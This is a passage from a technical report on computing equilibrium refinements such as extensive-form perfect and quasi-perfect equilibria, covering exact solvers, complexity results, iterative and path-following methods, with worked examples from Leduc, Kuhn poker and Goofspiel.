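Every line has the same matrix B₀ on the left, so the program factorizes it once and reuses the result. For each variable, the first nonzero coefficient in its series determines its sign at small ξ. If any of these coefficients is negative, the basis is unstable. The program uses a second expansion of the same kind to check whether another variable could improve the objective.

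If B₀ has no inverse, the series may begin with a negative power of ξ, which the algorithm factors out first. If all the coefficients computed so far are zero, the program has to decide when to stop. Farina and colleagues proved that an entry is identically zero if enough of its derivatives vanish. The number required grows in proportion to the number of equations times the highest power of ξ. Their implementation instead uses a quicker check, evaluating the entry at a random value of ξ. If the result is zero, the entry is zero everywhere with probability one.

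In the stop/leave game with the second mistake worth 2,000, the solver finds that player 2 should wait at a tremble of 1/10. The advantage of waiting is 2,000ξ − 5. Its first coefficient is −5, so the basis fails the test even though it is optimal at 1/10. The same happens at every tremble down to 1/320, where waiting is worth 6.25. At 1/640 waiting is worth 3.125, so the solver switches to taking the 5. The relevant entry is now 5 − 2,000ξ, whose first coefficient is positive, so the test confirms that player 2 takes the 5 in the limit.

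Repeated halving eventually brings the tremble to the worst-case value, where every optimal basis is stable, so the algorithm always stops after polynomially many rounds. Going from 1/10 to 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³ would take about 19,500 halvings, but in the experiments the algorithm never needed more than 17 rounds.

### What the exact solver can handle

Farina and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, several sizes of Leduc, and two versions of Goofspiel. The times in the table include solving the linear programs and running the stability tests.

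| Game | Nodes in the tree | Nash | QPE | EFPE | Final tremble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 5 ranks | 9,400 | 0.4 s | 7 s | 61 s | 1/2,560 |
| Leduc, 9 ranks | 55,000 | 4.9 s | 52 s | 23 min | 1/81,920 |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 54,000 | 61 s | 3.4 min | 2.5 min | 1/80 |

The QPE and the EFPE needed the same final tremble in each of these games. With the worst-case tremble, the solver found no EFPE for any of them within six hours, and it found a QPE only for five-rank Leduc.

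Computing a refinement still takes longer than computing a plain Nash equilibrium. Farina and colleagues put the ratio of running times at about 30 for nine-rank Leduc, but the times they list give about 11 for the QPE and about 280 for the EFPE. In Goofspiel the ratios are only about 3 and 2. The difference between the games probably comes from the arithmetic. The solver used ordinary floating-point numbers for trembles of at least 1/500 and exact fractions below that. In four-rank Goofspiel it never went below 1/80, whereas in nine-rank Leduc eight of the fourteen trembles required exact fractions.

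In five-rank Leduc, the basis was unstable at every tremble the solver tried from 1/10 to 1/1,280. The smallest tremble in the 2017 experiments with smoothing and regret minimization on this game was 0.001, which is within that range, so those runs were probably approximating equilibria whose basis was not yet final. Their strategies could still have been close to an EFPE, since a change of basis can change the probabilities only slightly.

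The largest games in the test have about 55,000 nodes. The smaller of the two Libratus endgames that Kroer and colleagues solved with the excessive gap technique has 54 million leaves, more than a thousand times as many as either nine-rank Leduc or four-rank Goofspiel. The stability test takes a smaller share of the time as the Leduc games grow, so the linear programs limit the size of game that can be solved.

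One way to reduce the computation is to perturb less of the game. *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) assumes that only the opponent makes mistakes, since a computer can carry out its own strategy perfectly. They found that a solver can compute this one-sided QPE more efficiently than any earlier refinement, and their experiments included a poker endgame that Libratus had played. Ganzfried's *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) derives a similar linear program that allows only for mistakes the player can observe. Both algorithms solve their programs at smaller and smaller trembles until a stopping test succeeds.

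### Taking the limit of the right quantity

A stable basis gives every sequence weight as a function of ξ. The limit must be of the action probabilities, as in the definition of an EFPE, so Miltersen and Sørensen divide the weights to get ratios of polynomials before letting ξ go to zero. The algorithm as printed in Farina and Gatti's 2017 paper sets ξ to zero in the weights themselves, which leaves the strategy undefined at any information set that the player's own moves rule out.

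Ganzfried makes this extraction explicit in an algorithm from November 2026. It computes an extensive-form proper equilibrium, a stricter form of EFPE in which the probability of a worse action at an information set, divided by that of a better one, must go to zero. By Cramer's rule, all sequence weights can share one denominator. An action's probability is the weight of its sequence divided by the weight of the parent sequence, so the denominator cancels and leaves N₁(ξ)/N₂(ξ), a ratio of two numerators. If the lowest power of ξ in N₁ is higher than the lowest power in N₂, the limit is zero. If the lowest powers are equal, the limit is the ratio of their coefficients. N₁ cannot have the lower power, since a probability cannot exceed one.

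In Ganzfried's tree, where a player leaves or goes in and then chooses 1 or 0, the numerators are

ξ + ξ² for going in, ξ for going in and choosing 1, ξ² for going in and choosing 0.

All three are zero at ξ = 0. But the probability of choosing 1 after going in is ξ/(ξ + ξ²), and its limit is 1 because the lowest power of ξ and its coefficient are the same in the numerator and the denominator. The probability of choosing 0 tends to zero. In the limit the player leaves, but the algorithm still finds the right choice if the player goes in by mistake.

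To rank mistakes by how much payoff they lose, Ganzfried divides the values 1, ξ, ξ², …, ξ^(m−1) by their sum and assigns them to the m actions at an information set in any order. The permitted probabilities are the mixtures of these assignments. With three actions and ξ = 0.1, the best action gets a probability of 0.901, the next 0.090 and the worst 0.009. There are m! orders, about 2.4·10¹⁸ for 20 actions, which is too many to list. Ganzfried instead writes every permitted mixture as a square table of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns all have the same sum. This takes only m² extra variables, or 400 for 20 actions.

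He then combines the constraints of both players into one system of equations that only equilibria of the perturbed game can satisfy. No objective remains, so the basis has to stay feasible and nothing else. For a system with R equations, powers of ξ up to D and coefficients up to C, it stays feasible below

ξ₀ = 1/(2H + 2), where H = R! · ((D + 1)C)^R.

With R = 100, D = 2 and C = 10, ξ₀ is about 10⁻³⁰⁶. The algorithm solves the system exactly at this value, without searching over larger trembles. It therefore runs in polynomial time, but it is probably slower than the halving method on games of any size. Ganzfried leaves an efficient implementation to future work and credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof.

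Other variants of properness are also tractable in zero-sum games. One variant ranks a player's complete plans for the game instead of single actions. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, find such an equilibrium with a finite sequence of linear programs. Another variant, like the QPE, ignores a player's own future mistakes. Hansen and Lund (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, find such an equilibrium with a single linear program.

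### Two players whose interests are not opposed

The polynomial-time guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. In any two-player game, equilibrium requires that a sequence exceed its minimum weight only if it is a best reply. Farina and Gatti write this as zᵀw = 0 with w = M(ξ)z + b, where z and w are nonnegative vectors. In a zero-sum game, M(ξ) plus its transpose is zero, so zᵀM(ξ)z is zero and the condition becomes zᵀb = 0, which is linear. In other games the quadratic term remains, leaving a linear complementarity problem. Lemke's algorithm solves it by following a path of corners, and the path can be exponentially long.

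PPAD is a class of problems in which a path-following argument of this kind guarantees a solution. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest problems, called PPAD-complete, which include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Computing a QPE or an EFPE is also PPAD-complete, so by this measure it is no harder than computing a Nash equilibrium. For two players, even the worst-case tremble has only polynomially many digits.

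The complexity of computing a proper equilibrium that ranks complete plans was open for almost two decades, because a player can have exponentially many plans. In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that computing such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players. They also showed that the traditional perturbation, which sorts all plans by payoff, makes best responses at least as hard to compute as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Their method instead ranks single coordinates of the strategy, and they prove, without listing the plans, that probabilities in the right order exist for all of them. But if the strategy sets are arbitrary polytopes instead of treeplexes, finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even for two players. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is the first natural class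 of games in which a refinement is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

### Three or more players

With three players, every equilibrium of a game may involve irrational probabilities, so an algorithm can only approximate them. Etessami proved that finding a point within a given distance of an EFPE, a QPE or a sequential equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete, as it is for a Nash equilibrium. FIXPₐ contains the problems that reduce to finding a point near a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. The problem is only PPAD-complete if it is enough to find a perturbed equilibrium from which no player can gain much by deviating.

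Checking a proposed answer is harder for refinements than for Nash equilibria. *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (2008) shows that it is NP-hard to check whether given strategies form a perfect equilibrium of a three-player game. The proof reduces from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether players 2 and 3, mixing independently, can hold player 1 below some number r. It gives each player one extra action, so that checking whether it is a perfect equilibrium for all three to play it solves the original problem. Player 1's extra action must be a best reply to the other two players' trembles. Such trembles exist if players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 below r, but not if player 1 can always get more than r.

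The trembles also become much smaller. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) shows that approximating a perfect equilibrium belongs to FIXPₐ for games in which each player moves once. The proof uses a doubly exponentially small tremble, like 1/2^(2ⁿ). A circuit can produce such a number by squaring 1/2 n times, but an ordinary computer would need 2ⁿ binary digits to write it down.

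Anagnostides and colleagues proved, in work first posted in 2025, that trembles this small can be necessary. Their earlier example needed 4n + 1 players, but another has three players and a number of actions proportional to n. All three players receive the same payoff, so it is a potential game, in which a single function records how much any player gains by changing strategy. For every tremble between 1/2^(2ⁿ) and 1/(4n), the perturbed game has an exact equilibrium that is at least on the order of 1/n away from every Nash equilibrium of the original game. With n = 20, this includes trembles as small as about 10⁻³¹⁵⁶⁵³. Trembles in this range can therefore give wrong answers in the three-player game, whereas the corresponding bound for five-rank Leduc, 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³, is only a worst-case guarantee, and the solver succeeded there with a tremble of 1/2,560.

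In potential games, an algorithm can avoid these numbers by treating ξ as a symbol and looking only for equilibria in which nobody randomizes in the limit. Players take turns switching to their best reply, and the algorithm compares payoffs as polynomials in ξ. Each switch takes polynomial time, and the process always ends at a perfect equilibrium. However, Anagnostides and colleagues found games in which it can take exponentially many switches, although ordinary best replies reach a Nash equilibrium after polynomially many. They also found games where the opposite happens.

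The doubly exponential trembles arise because three players' probabilities multiply one another. If each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games against the others, the equilibrium conditions form a linear complementarity problem again, and a tremble with polynomially many digits is small enough for any number of players.

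## Can an iterative method converge to an exact refinement?

Exact algorithms find the limit of vanishing trembles only in small games, while iterative methods handle far larger games at a fixed tremble. An obvious way to combine the two is to shrink the tremble while an iterative method runs. Kroer et al. (2017) and Farina et al. (2017) both suggested this and named the same two difficulties. First, the set of permitted strategies grows as the tremble shrinks, but their convergence proofs assume a fixed set. Second, the tremble has to shrink at the right speed. If it shrinks too fast, the method probably misses the refinement, and if too slowly, forced mistakes keep the Nash gap high.

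The proof for the excessive gap technique (EGT) relies on the excessive gap condition, f_μ₂(x) ≤ φ_μ₁(y), and fails when the strategy sets grow. Shrinking the tremble gives both players new replies, which raises f and lowers φ, so a pair of strategies that met the condition may no longer meet it.

Regret matching works better with a changing tremble, at least at a single decision. The strategy mixes forced play with a free part z, q = ξ + (1 − nξ)z, and the program can run ordinary regret matching+ on z whatever the tremble is in each round. If payoffs differ by at most L, forced play lowers the payoff by at most nξL per round. After T rounds, the average regret against any strategy, even one that never trembles, is therefore at most L√n/√T plus nL times the average tremble. So when each player moves only once, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium under any schedule that sends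 the tremble to zero. Convergence is slow because the average includes the early rounds. If the tremble is 0.1 for the first half of a run and 0.001 for the second, the average strategy still makes every possible mistake at least 5 percent of the time.

Whether the limit is also a refinement depends on how fast the tremble ξ shrinks. At a decision that play reaches only after k mistakes, payoffs are multiplied by ξᵏ. If k is 3 and the tremble in round t is t^(−1/2), these factors add up to only 2.6 over an infinite run, which is equivalent to less than three full rounds of experience at that decision. With a tremble of t^(−1/4), they add up to about 400 after a hundred million rounds, but the tremble is then still 0.01. The sum stays finite whenever the tremble shrinks as a power of t faster than t^(−1/k), so the tremble must shrink more slowly in games where k is larger.

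### A separate game for every tremble

Bernasconi and colleagues published the first iterative algorithm with a proof of convergence to an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) in 2024. They avoid both the growing set and the averaging by working in stages. Each stage has its own fixed tremble ξ and its own fixed weight μ on an entropy term, which they write as 1/λ. The players solve

min over x of max over y of xᵀAy + μ·d₁(x) − μ·d₂(y),

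where d₁ and d₂ are dilated entropies with the same recursive constants as in the smoothing method. At an information set with probabilities w, the local function is

Σᵢ (wᵢ − ξ) ln(wᵢ − ξ).

The entropy's slope becomes infinite as any wᵢ approaches the tremble ξ, so the solution always keeps every wᵢ above ξ. The entropy also gives each stage a single solution to which the current strategy can converge.

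This function differs slightly from the one Kroer and colleagues used because it does not stretch the small simplex back to full size. The smoothed best response is therefore (1 − nξ)·softmax(g) + ξ, without the factor 1 − nξ inside the softmax. In the earlier example, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 and a tremble of 0.05, (0.615, 0.258, 0.127) is now the maximizer, although it was not for the stretched entropy.

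Bernasconi and colleagues solve a single stage's game with optimistic mirror descent. Each player keeps a current strategy and an anchor. In every iteration, the player moves the anchor one step toward a better reply to the opponent's current strategy, then takes a second step from the new anchor against the same opposing strategy to get the next current strategy. The second step in effect assumes that the opponent's strategy will hardly change.

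Matching pennies shows why the guess helps. Let each player's deviation be their probability of playing heads minus 1/2, and suppose that in every round each player changes their deviation by 0.1 times the other player's. Without the guess, the two deviations circle around zero and their combined size grows by 0.5 percent per round. With the guess, it shrinks by 0.5 percent per round, so the current strategies converge and the program doesn't have to average them or carry over mistakes from earlier trembles.

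Each step has a closed form. At an information set with a local constant of 1, a step of size η from the anchor w̃ gives

wᵢ − ξ proportional to (w̃ᵢ − ξ)^(1/(1+ημ)) · exp(ηgᵢ/(1+ημ)),

with the total scaled to 1 − nξ. The exponent on the anchor is slightly below one, so every step pulls the strategy a little toward an even mix, and this pull gives the method its speed. On the whole treeplex, the update again needs one pass up the tree and one down.

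For a small enough η, the bound on the distance to the stage's solution shrinks by a factor of at least √(1+ημ) per iteration. With η = 0.5 and μ = 0.01, it halves about every 280 iterations. With the same η and μ = 0.0001, halving takes about 28,000 iterations. Stronger entropy regularization therefore speeds up convergence but distorts the game more.

When a stage ends, the program reduces ξ and μ and starts the next stage from its current strategies. These satisfy the new constraints because the new trembles are smaller. Stage s lasts bˢ iterations for some b > 1, so later stages, whose games are harder to solve, run longer.

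### How fast must the entropy fade?

The entropy weight μ and the tremble ξ both go to zero, and in the 3×3 game the limit depended on which vanished faster. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that every game has a threshold θ(ξ) such that the solutions of the stages lead to an EFPE if μ always stays below θ(ξ). At a fixed tremble, the solution with entropy approaches an equilibrium of the perturbed game as μ goes to zero, so θ(ξ) can be chosen small enough to keep the two less than ξ apart. As ξ goes to zero, this distance vanishes, so the solutions have the same limit as the perturbed equilibria, which is an EFPE by definition.

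The theorem does not give a formula for θ. An earlier version of the work, *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022), stated the condition as μ < ξᵈ for a large enough d. Its proof treated the λ needed for a given accuracy as bounded over all trembles, but in the 3×3 game λ has to grow at least in proportion to 1/ξ. A condition of this form may still be enough in two-player games, where the payoff differences that trembles create shrink only like powers of ξ.

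A small game shows how large the power must be, although the calculation is not in either version. Player 1 can stop or go on, k times in a row, and pays player 2 one unit each time for going on. If player 1 goes on all k times, player 2 can take another 5 or leave it. Going on is always a costly mistake, so player 1 does it with a probability of almost exactly ξ each time, and play reaches player 2 with probability ξᵏ. Player 2 gains 5ξᵏ from taking the money. The entropy term at player 2's decision has a weight of 2μ, which does not shrink with the probability of getting there, because the dilated entropy scales only with the player's own earlier moves. Apart from the forced minimum, player 2 therefore takes the money with odds of

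exp(5ξᵏ/(2μ)) to 1.

These odds go to infinity only if μ vanishes faster than ξᵏ. Bernasconi and colleagues use λ = 1/ξ², or μ = ξ², in their experiments, which is fast enough after one mistake. After two mistakes, the odds stay at exp(2.5) to 1 at every tremble size, so player 2 leaves the money 7.6 percent of the time even in the limit, with an information-set regret of 0.38. After three mistakes, the odds approach 1 to 1 and the regret approaches 2.5. In the only EFPE, player 2 always takes the money.

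So d must be greater than the largest number of opponent mistakes that can come before a relevant decision. In Kuhn poker this number is one, so μ = ξ² is fast enough by this test. In Leduc hold'em the opponent can move four times before a player's last decision, so this schedule may fail at some rare information sets.

Entropy also makes the path of solutions smooth, but the path can still be steep. In the game where player 2 can take 5 or wait for a second mistake worth 2,000, the perturbed equilibrium jumps at ξ = 0.0025. With μ = ξ², the odds in favor of taking are exp((5 − 2,000ξ)/(2ξ)) to 1, so the probability of taking rises from 27 to 73 percent as ξ falls from 0.1 percent above 0.0025 to 0.1 percent below it. If a method reduces the tremble in large steps, the solution would in effect still jump between steps, and the previous solution would be a poor starting point.

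### What the guarantee costs

The theorem requires each stage to last at least 2/(ημ²) iterations so that the stage's error stays comparable to μ. The weight μ can then fall no faster than 1/√T, and the bound on the Nash gap, which is proportional to μ, also falls like 1/√T. This bound omits the loss that the trembles cause in the original game. That loss is proportional to ξ and eventually much larger than μ.

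Bernasconi and colleagues do not prove a convergence rate for the distance to an EFPE. Even in matrix games without trembles, proving one would require knowing how fast entropy-regularized equilibria approach their limit as the regularization goes to zero, which they describe as an open problem.

The theorem seems to require much longer stages than necessary. The distance shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, so reducing it to the order of μ takes only about (2/(ημ))·ln(1/μ) iterations. For η = 0.5 and μ = 10⁻⁴, this is about 370,000 iterations, compared with 400 million under the theorem's condition. With shorter stages, μ could decrease almost as fast as 1/T.

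Either way, μ must also be smaller than ξᵏ, which limits how fast the tremble can shrink. The table shows the smallest tremble that satisfies both conditions after ten million iterations, with constants and logarithms left out.

| Opponent mistakes before the decision | μ must vanish faster than | Smallest tremble if μ falls like 1/√T | Smallest tremble if μ falls like 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ξ | 0.0003 | 10⁻⁷ |
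| 2 | ξ² | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | ξ³ | 0.07 | 0.005 |

The exact solver needed a tremble of 1/2,560 to find a stable basis for five-rank Leduc. With three mistakes, an iterative method would reach that tremble after roughly 10¹⁰ iterations on the faster schedule and 10²⁰ on the proven one. Its output would not show that the tremble was small enough, because the method never tests whether a basis is stable.

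### The 2024 experiments

Bernasconi and colleagues compared their method with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) and EGT, both unperturbed and with trembles of 0.01 and 0.001. They ran every method for ten million iterations and measured the Nash gap and the average information-set regret. They evaluated the average strategy for CFR and the current strategy for the other methods. The games were Kuhn poker, Leduc with three and five ranks, Goofspiel with three cards, the 3×3 game, and a deep version of rock-paper-scissors that they designed.

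In the deep version, player 1 can end the game with the first move and does so in every equilibrium. Otherwise, the players alternate through further moves before reaching rock-paper-scissors. Any play after the first move is compatible with a Nash equilibrium, and a method without exploration rarely reaches the last decisions.

The new method had the lowest average information-set regret in the tree games tested. It also had the smallest Nash gap in Kuhn poker and in both sizes of Leduc, by two orders of magnitude in the larger one. In the 3×3 game, it came closest to the perfect equilibrium.

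In the deep rock-paper-scissors game, plain CFR's Nash gap was two orders of magnitude smaller than that of every other method. Bernasconi and colleagues leave the reason open. One likely cause is that a Nash equilibrium is easy to find there, since player 1 only has to learn to stop at once, while the new method keeps forcing player 1 to go on with probability ξ. In the 2022 version, their method also had a larger Nash gap in Goofspiel than CFR and ordinary optimistic mirror descent.

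The comparison favors the new method in two ways. It uses plain CFR as the competitor, although CFR+ is usually much faster. It also uses average regret, which can hide a few very bad decisions, such as those after two or more mistakes where μ = ξ² is too slow. The largest regret, which the 2017 papers used, would reveal them.

The printed parameters cannot have produced these results. Bernasconi and colleagues give a stage length of 1.001ˢ and a tremble of 0.9999ˢ in stage s. The first s stages then last about 1,000·1.001ˢ iterations in total, so ten million iterations end around stage 9,200, where the tremble is still 0.4. At an information set with three actions, the minimum probabilities would add up to 1.2, so no permitted strategy exists in Leduc, Goofspiel or the 3×3 game. In Kuhn poker, where every decision has two actions, this tremble would force player 2 to fold the best card against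 a bet 40 percent of the time. Since player 1 must also bet at least 40 percent of the time, player 2 would lose at least 0.16 chips per game from these folds alone, but the Kuhn plot shows gaps as small as 10⁻⁵.

The tremble in this schedule falls only like T^(−1/10), and reaching 0.01 would take about 10²³ iterations. The printed step size of 2 also exceeds the convergence theorem's limit of about 0.53 for the 3×3 game. The 2022 version has the same numbers, so the mistake is not a typo introduced in a later version. The runs must have used other values, and Bernasconi and colleagues released no code to show which. The theorems do not depend on the printed values, but nobody can reproduce the plots from the paper.

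### Shrinking the tremble when the regret is low

Ren and colleagues decide when to shrink the tremble by measuring regret. They run regret matching+ on the corners and add their penalty on the distance from a reference strategy. After every T passes over the tree, they make the current strategy the new reference and compute the largest information-set regret. If it is below a threshold, they multiply both the tremble and the threshold by a fixed factor.

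Ren and colleagues' theorems cover only a fixed tremble. Within a stage, at least one of the first T strategies lies within a distance of order 1/√T of the stage's solution. Over many stages, the current strategy converges to an equilibrium of the perturbed game if T goes to infinity in every stage. They conclude that the version with shrinking trembles converges to an EFPE, but they argue only that each stage converges.

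The stopping rule would not guarantee convergence to an EFPE. The five-rank Leduc experiments start with a tremble of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5 and halve both after each stage, so the threshold is always five times the tremble. In the 3×3 game, a column player who splits probability evenly between columns 1 and 3 has a regret of only about 0.07ξ, so the test would pass and the tremble would shrink before the method had to correct the mistake. If the test keeps passing, the largest regret goes to zero, which is enough for a sequential equilibrium but not for an EFPE. Whether the method also finds the correct column depends on how many passes each stage lasts.

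The rule worked well in practice. The final tremble was at most 0.001 in every game, and the Nash gap fell almost like 1/T. Ren and colleagues report better results than CFR+, EGT and the 2024 method of Bernasconi and colleagues on both the gap and the largest information-set regret. This is the only independent test of the Bernasconi method in this report. The regret jumped after some reductions of the tremble, since each reduction moves the solution that the method is approaching. In Liar's dice the best setting was T = 1. The reference then always equals the current strategy, so the penalty disappears and the method becomes CFR+ with a shrinking tremble. It reduced the largest regret below 10⁻¹⁰. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the game's strict equilibrium, in which every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff, because the current strategy of CFR+ converges in such games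 even without the penalty.

The settings needed tuning for each game. The best factor for shrinking the tremble ranged from 0.1 in three-rank Leduc, where one reduction took the tremble from 0.01 to 0.001, to 0.95 in three-card Goofspiel, where it took about 90 reductions to get from 0.1 to 0.001. A user with a new large game would not know which factor to choose.

Better guarantees for the current strategy could simplify such methods. In a matrix game, the corner construction turns the perturbed game into an ordinary matrix game with payoffs BᵀAC, where the columns of B and C are the corners of the two players' perturbed strategy sets. Results for matrix games, such as the rate in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, should therefore apply at any fixed tremble. However, the constants in such rates usually depend on the payoffs, and near-ties between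 actions become closer as the tremble shrinks, so the rate may get worse at the small trembles needed for a refinement.

### Following a path of equilibria

Path-following methods come from economics and track the solution itself instead of approximating a series of games. They express the equilibrium conditions as equations with an extra variable t. The equations are designed so that the solution is easy to find at the starting value of t. As t goes to zero, the solution moves along a curve that ends at an equilibrium of the original game. A program typically takes a short step in the direction of the curve, corrects the error with Newton's method, and repeats.

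Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, built such a method for games with any number of players. It computes a normal-form perfect equilibrium, in which players tremble between complete plans for the game instead of single actions. The method adds a logarithmic barrier to the payoffs, made up of multiples of the logarithms of the player's probabilities, to keep those probabilities positive. It then follows a path as a variable t, which controls both the barrier and the strategy set, falls from 2 to 0. The first part of the path leads to a unique starting point, and the second leads to a normal-form perfect equilibrium. Hou and colleagues prove that a smooth path exists from any starting strategy that plays every sequence with positive probability.

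A logarithmic barrier produces its own trembles, because a player who maximizes Σ gᵢwᵢ + t Σ ln wᵢ plays an action that is worse by Δ with probability about t/Δ. With entropy, this probability falls exponentially in Δ/μ, which is why the incentive to avoid column 1 disappeared in the 3×3 game. With a barrier of equal weight for both players, row 3 keeps a probability of about 5.6t, and column 1 is worse than column 3 by about 2.2t. But the barrier also gives the column player a reward proportional to t for using both columns. The two effects balance when column 1 has probability about 0.137, which is closer to the correct value than entropy's 1/6 but still wrong. A barrier, like entropy, therefore needs a separate perturbation that vanishes more slowly than the smoothing term.

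Each step of Newton's method solves a linear system with an unknown for every sequence of every player, which in a large game takes far more computation than a pass over the tree. However, the method does not require a two-player zero-sum game, whereas the argument that average strategies approach equilibrium does. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2026) extends path-following in sequence form to normal-form proper equilibria.

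## Which refinement can these methods approximate?

The smoothing method and perturbed CFR+ both set a minimum probability for each individual action. As these minimums shrink to zero, the limit of the resulting equilibria is an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE), in which players guard against their own later mistakes as well as the opponent's. A program that carries out its strategy without error doesn't need to guard against its own mistakes, and several game theorists prefer the quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE), in which players allow only for the opponent's future mistakes.

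### Distrusting one's own hand

The simplest example of the difference is a game tree from Ganzfried, a zero-sum version of a game by Kohlberg and Mertens. One player chooses Out or In. Out gives that player a payoff of 1. In leads to a second choice by the same player, where G gives 1 and B gives 0. The opponent never moves.

With a tremble of 0.01, the player must choose B with probability at least 0.01 after In, so In is worth at most 0.99. In is worth less than Out for every positive tremble, though the difference shrinks with the tremble, so the only EFPE is to choose Out, and G after In.

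A player who is sure of choosing G is indifferent between In and Out. The perturbed game for the QPE preserves this indifference because it sets minimum weights on whole sequences, ε for a sequence of one action and ε² for a sequence of two, where ε is the size of the tremble. The player's payoff is 1 − x(In, B), so the player does best by holding x(In, B) at ε², which is possible whether In has a weight of 0.01 or 0.99. At ε = 0.01, the probability of B after In is 1 in 100 if In has a weight of 0.01, and about 1 in 10,000 if it has a weight of 0.99. The expected loss is ε² in both cases, so it does not affect the first choice.

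With a small addition to the game, this caution leads the player to choose a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose that after G the opponent must pay either 1 or 1.5, so that paying 1.5 is a mistake. With a tremble of 0.01 on every action, G is worth 1.005, but In is worth only 0.99 · 1.005, or about 0.995, so the player still prefers Out. Yet Out is weakly dominated, because going in and choosing G never earns less and earns more whenever the opponent pays 1.5. In the QPE the player goes in.

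Uniform trembles thus lead to two different answers in this game. The EFPE definition also permits unequal trembles, and In becomes the better choice if the opponent errs more than about twice as often as the player. In some other games, unequal trembles cannot remove the difference. In their 2018 paper on exact algorithms, Farina and colleagues note that the sets of EFPEs and QPEs can be disjoint, and that a QPE never uses a weakly dominated strategy.

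Mertens made this argument for the QPE in 1995. *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements* (Farina, 2021) quotes him calling the "quasi" concept "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". Optimal play after mistakes and avoidance of dominated strategies are both desirable, and neither implies the other. An EFPE guarantees only the first, while a QPE guarantees both. In two-player games, a QPE is also a perfect equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a complete plan at the start. Farina and Sandholm describe the preference for the QPE as a consensus in the literature.

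The EFPE suits players who really do risk a mistake at every move, such as a person playing a long game under time pressure or a robot with an unreliable gripper. They should avoid positions where one slip loses a lot. If the player in the last example truly chooses B one time in a hundred, Out is the right choice, but it is the wrong choice for a poker program that doesn't make these mistakes. Removing the forced mistakes from a finished strategy doesn't fix this, because the strategy was computed on the assumption that they would happen and so still plays Out.

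### Why sequence-level trembles break the recursion

With action-level trembles, the minimum weight of a sequence is proportional to the weight p of its parent sequence, so the permitted probabilities at an information set don't depend on the player's earlier play. The QPE's rule instead requires the last action in a sequence of d actions to have a probability of at least εᵈ/p, which does depend on earlier play.

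Both 2017 constructions need the constraints at each information set to be independent of play elsewhere, and sequence-level bounds remove that independence. The smoothed best response is computed from the lowest information sets up, but with these bounds the best distribution at each set depends on p, the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead there, which is not yet known. In counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the corners of the permitted set would move from round to round, so regrets stored against the old corners would not apply to the new ones. Splitting regret into local regrets also assumes that a comparison strategy can choose its behavior at one information set regardless of what it does at others. Farina and colleagues noted in 2017 that constraints across information sets still required linear programming.

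Farina and Sandholm use a small game to show that giving every sequence the same minimum weight ε can lead to a limit that is not even subgame perfect. Player 1 can take 2 at once or go on. If player 1 goes on, player 2 chooses r or s. After s, player 1 chooses between two actions that both pay 0. After r, player 1 chooses between c, which pays 1, and d, which pays −2. Going on is a mistake, so player 1 gives it as little weight as possible. But c and d each need a weight of ε, so the smallest possible total is 2ε, which player 1 must split evenly between them. (The printed solution has 4ε, which is more than necessary.) Player 2 then gains 0.5 on average from r and nothing from s, so player 2 chooses r. The split stays even as ε shrinks, so in the limit player 1 plays d half the time, although c pays 3 more.

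The minimum weights must therefore shrink with depth, and this shrinkage also suggests how to repair the recursion. The derivation that follows is an inference and does not come from any of these papers. Take an information set with n actions whose parent sequence has weight p, and write ℓ for εᵈ, the minimum weight of each sequence that ends there. Give every action its minimum and divide the rest according to an ordinary distribution z:

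xᵢ = ℓ + (p − nℓ)·zᵢ.

The parent's minimum is εᵈ⁻¹, so p − nℓ is nonnegative when nε ≤ 1. Every distribution z is then allowed for any p, so the local choice no longer depends on earlier play.

In the example with L, R, S and T, let ε be 0.05, and suppose the player's z is (0.6, 0.4) at the first decision and (1, 0) at the second. L gets a weight of 0.05 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.59. LT gets its minimum of 0.0025 and LS gets the remaining 0.5875. If L had only its minimum weight of 0.05, LT would still have 0.0025, so the player would choose T one time in twenty after L.

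Extra weight on L goes entirely to S here, so L is worth as much as S. In general, an additional unit of parent weight is worth the average payoff under z, with no deduction for the player's own forced mistakes. This is the attitude a QPE requires, and it means that the values vⱼ(a) are those of ordinary CFR, computed with z. The difference between a comparison strategy x̂ and the current strategy x again splits into local pieces:

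x̂ᵀg − xᵀg = Σⱼ (x̂_p − nⱼℓⱼ) · Σ_a (ẑⱼ(a) − zⱼ(a))·vⱼ(a).

The factor in front of each local regret lies between 0 and 1, so the usual CFR bound still holds. Each player runs ordinary regret matching+ on z and uses the formula for xᵢ only to compute the sequence weights, which are used in the opponent's payoffs and the running average. The players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium of the QPE's perturbed game.

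The same substitution works for smoothing if the local entropy applies to z and is multiplied by p − nℓ instead of p. The smoothed best response is then the plain softmax of the payoffs, and the lower bound on the curvature still holds if nε is at most 1.

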